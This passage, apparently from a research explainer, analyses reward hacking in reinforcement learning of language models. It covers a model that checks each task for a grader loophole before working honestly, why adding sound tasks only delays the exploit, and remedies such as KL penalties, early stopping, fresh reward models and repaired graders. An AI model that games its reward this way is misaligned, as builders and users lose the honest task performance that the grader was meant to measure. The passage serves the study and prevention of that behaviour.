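If the model can tell the bad tasks from the sound ones, the sound tasks offer little protection. The formula for the best distribution under a KL penalty applies to each prompt separately, so the exploit rate on the ten bad tasks still ends up at 97%. GRPO likewise compares an attempt only with other attempts at the same task. With a fixed number of training steps, adding sound tasks makes the bad ones come up less often, which delays the exploit but doesn't prevent it.

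Dilution works very well if the model can't tell the tasks apart and tries the exploit equally often on all of them. If a share q of the tasks is exploitable, the exploit has an expected reward of q, compared with 0.2 for honest work, so training eliminates the exploit whenever fewer than a fifth of the tasks are exploitable.

A capable model could instead look for a loophole first and work honestly if there is none. Assuming that looking costs nothing, this strategy earns

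`q + 0.2(1 − q)`

which beats 0.2 for any q above zero. With 1% of tasks exploitable, its lead is only 0.008. Under the repeated filtering of the worked example, a model that started with this strategy in 1% of attempts would need about 117 rounds to use it in half of them, compared with three rounds when every task was exploitable. Sound tasks therefore help a lot against blind exploits, but against a model that checks for loopholes they mostly buy time.

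Training on a greater variety of environments could even make reward exploitation worse. *Physics of RL* presents a mathematical toy model of training in which each attempt involves either reasoning about the reward or using task-specific skills. As the number of different environments grows, reasoning about the reward becomes more likely to dominate, provided that it gives an advantage on average and transfers to new environments at least as well as the task-specific skills do. The rarer this reasoning is at the start, the more environments it needs to become dominant. The model leaves out a lot, including the possibility that task-specific skills also help when an attempt involves reasoning about the reward. One commenter also objects that it doesn't account for the difficulty of learning either skill.

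Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a formal framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common, which could help test arguments like this one. If the toy model is right, builders face a trade-off, because adding new environments is also the most reliable way to make a model more capable. This may be less of a concern for a model like Qwen 3, whose hacks seem not to spread beyond the environments where it learned them.

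### Penalties, early stopping and better graders

A stronger KL penalty keeps the exploit rarer in the worked example.

| β | Exploits at the optimum |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97% |
| 0.2 | 36% |
| 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 1 | 2.2% |

The penalty limits every change that training makes to the model, including improvements in honest work. Gao and colleagues found that it gave no better gold score at a given KL divergence than stopping the run earlier, though they suspected that this depended on their settings. In the example, a β of 0.5 and stopping after one round both leave exploits at 4.8%. The reward keeps rising throughout the run, so a builder needs some other measure to decide when to stop, such as having people read a sample of attempts.

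Another option is to replace the grader during training with one that has learned from the model's latest attempts. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run of length d into k stages, with a fresh reward model for each, would add

`b · d · log k`

to the final gold score. This assumes that each new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances covered in each stage add up. They didn't test it, and the gain can't continue for ever more stages.

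Repairing the grader removes the cause, and the repair doesn't have to be perfect. In the worked example, the repaired grader has to catch more than 80% of exploits, so that an exploit's average reward falls below the 0.2 that honest work gets. If it catches only 70%, an exploit still averages 0.3, its odds grow by half each round, and it still takes over, but later. If the builder repairs the grader after round four and it catches 90%, the odds halve each round, and exploits fall back to 1% in between nine and ten rounds.

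Harder tasks, which labs value because they stay useful for longer, require more accurate graders. If honest attempts succeed only 2% of the time, near the lowest pass rate that labs accept, the grader has to catch more than 98% of exploits. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes a great many iterations to check a task for reward hacking.

A fair test of any remedy also needs a comparison with a model trained in an environment without the loophole. *Steering RL Training* makes this comparison for models trained in an environment with a loophole, each with a different intervention. If they were compared only with a model that exploits the loophole and received no intervention, a remedy would look good even if it merely slowed the exploit down.
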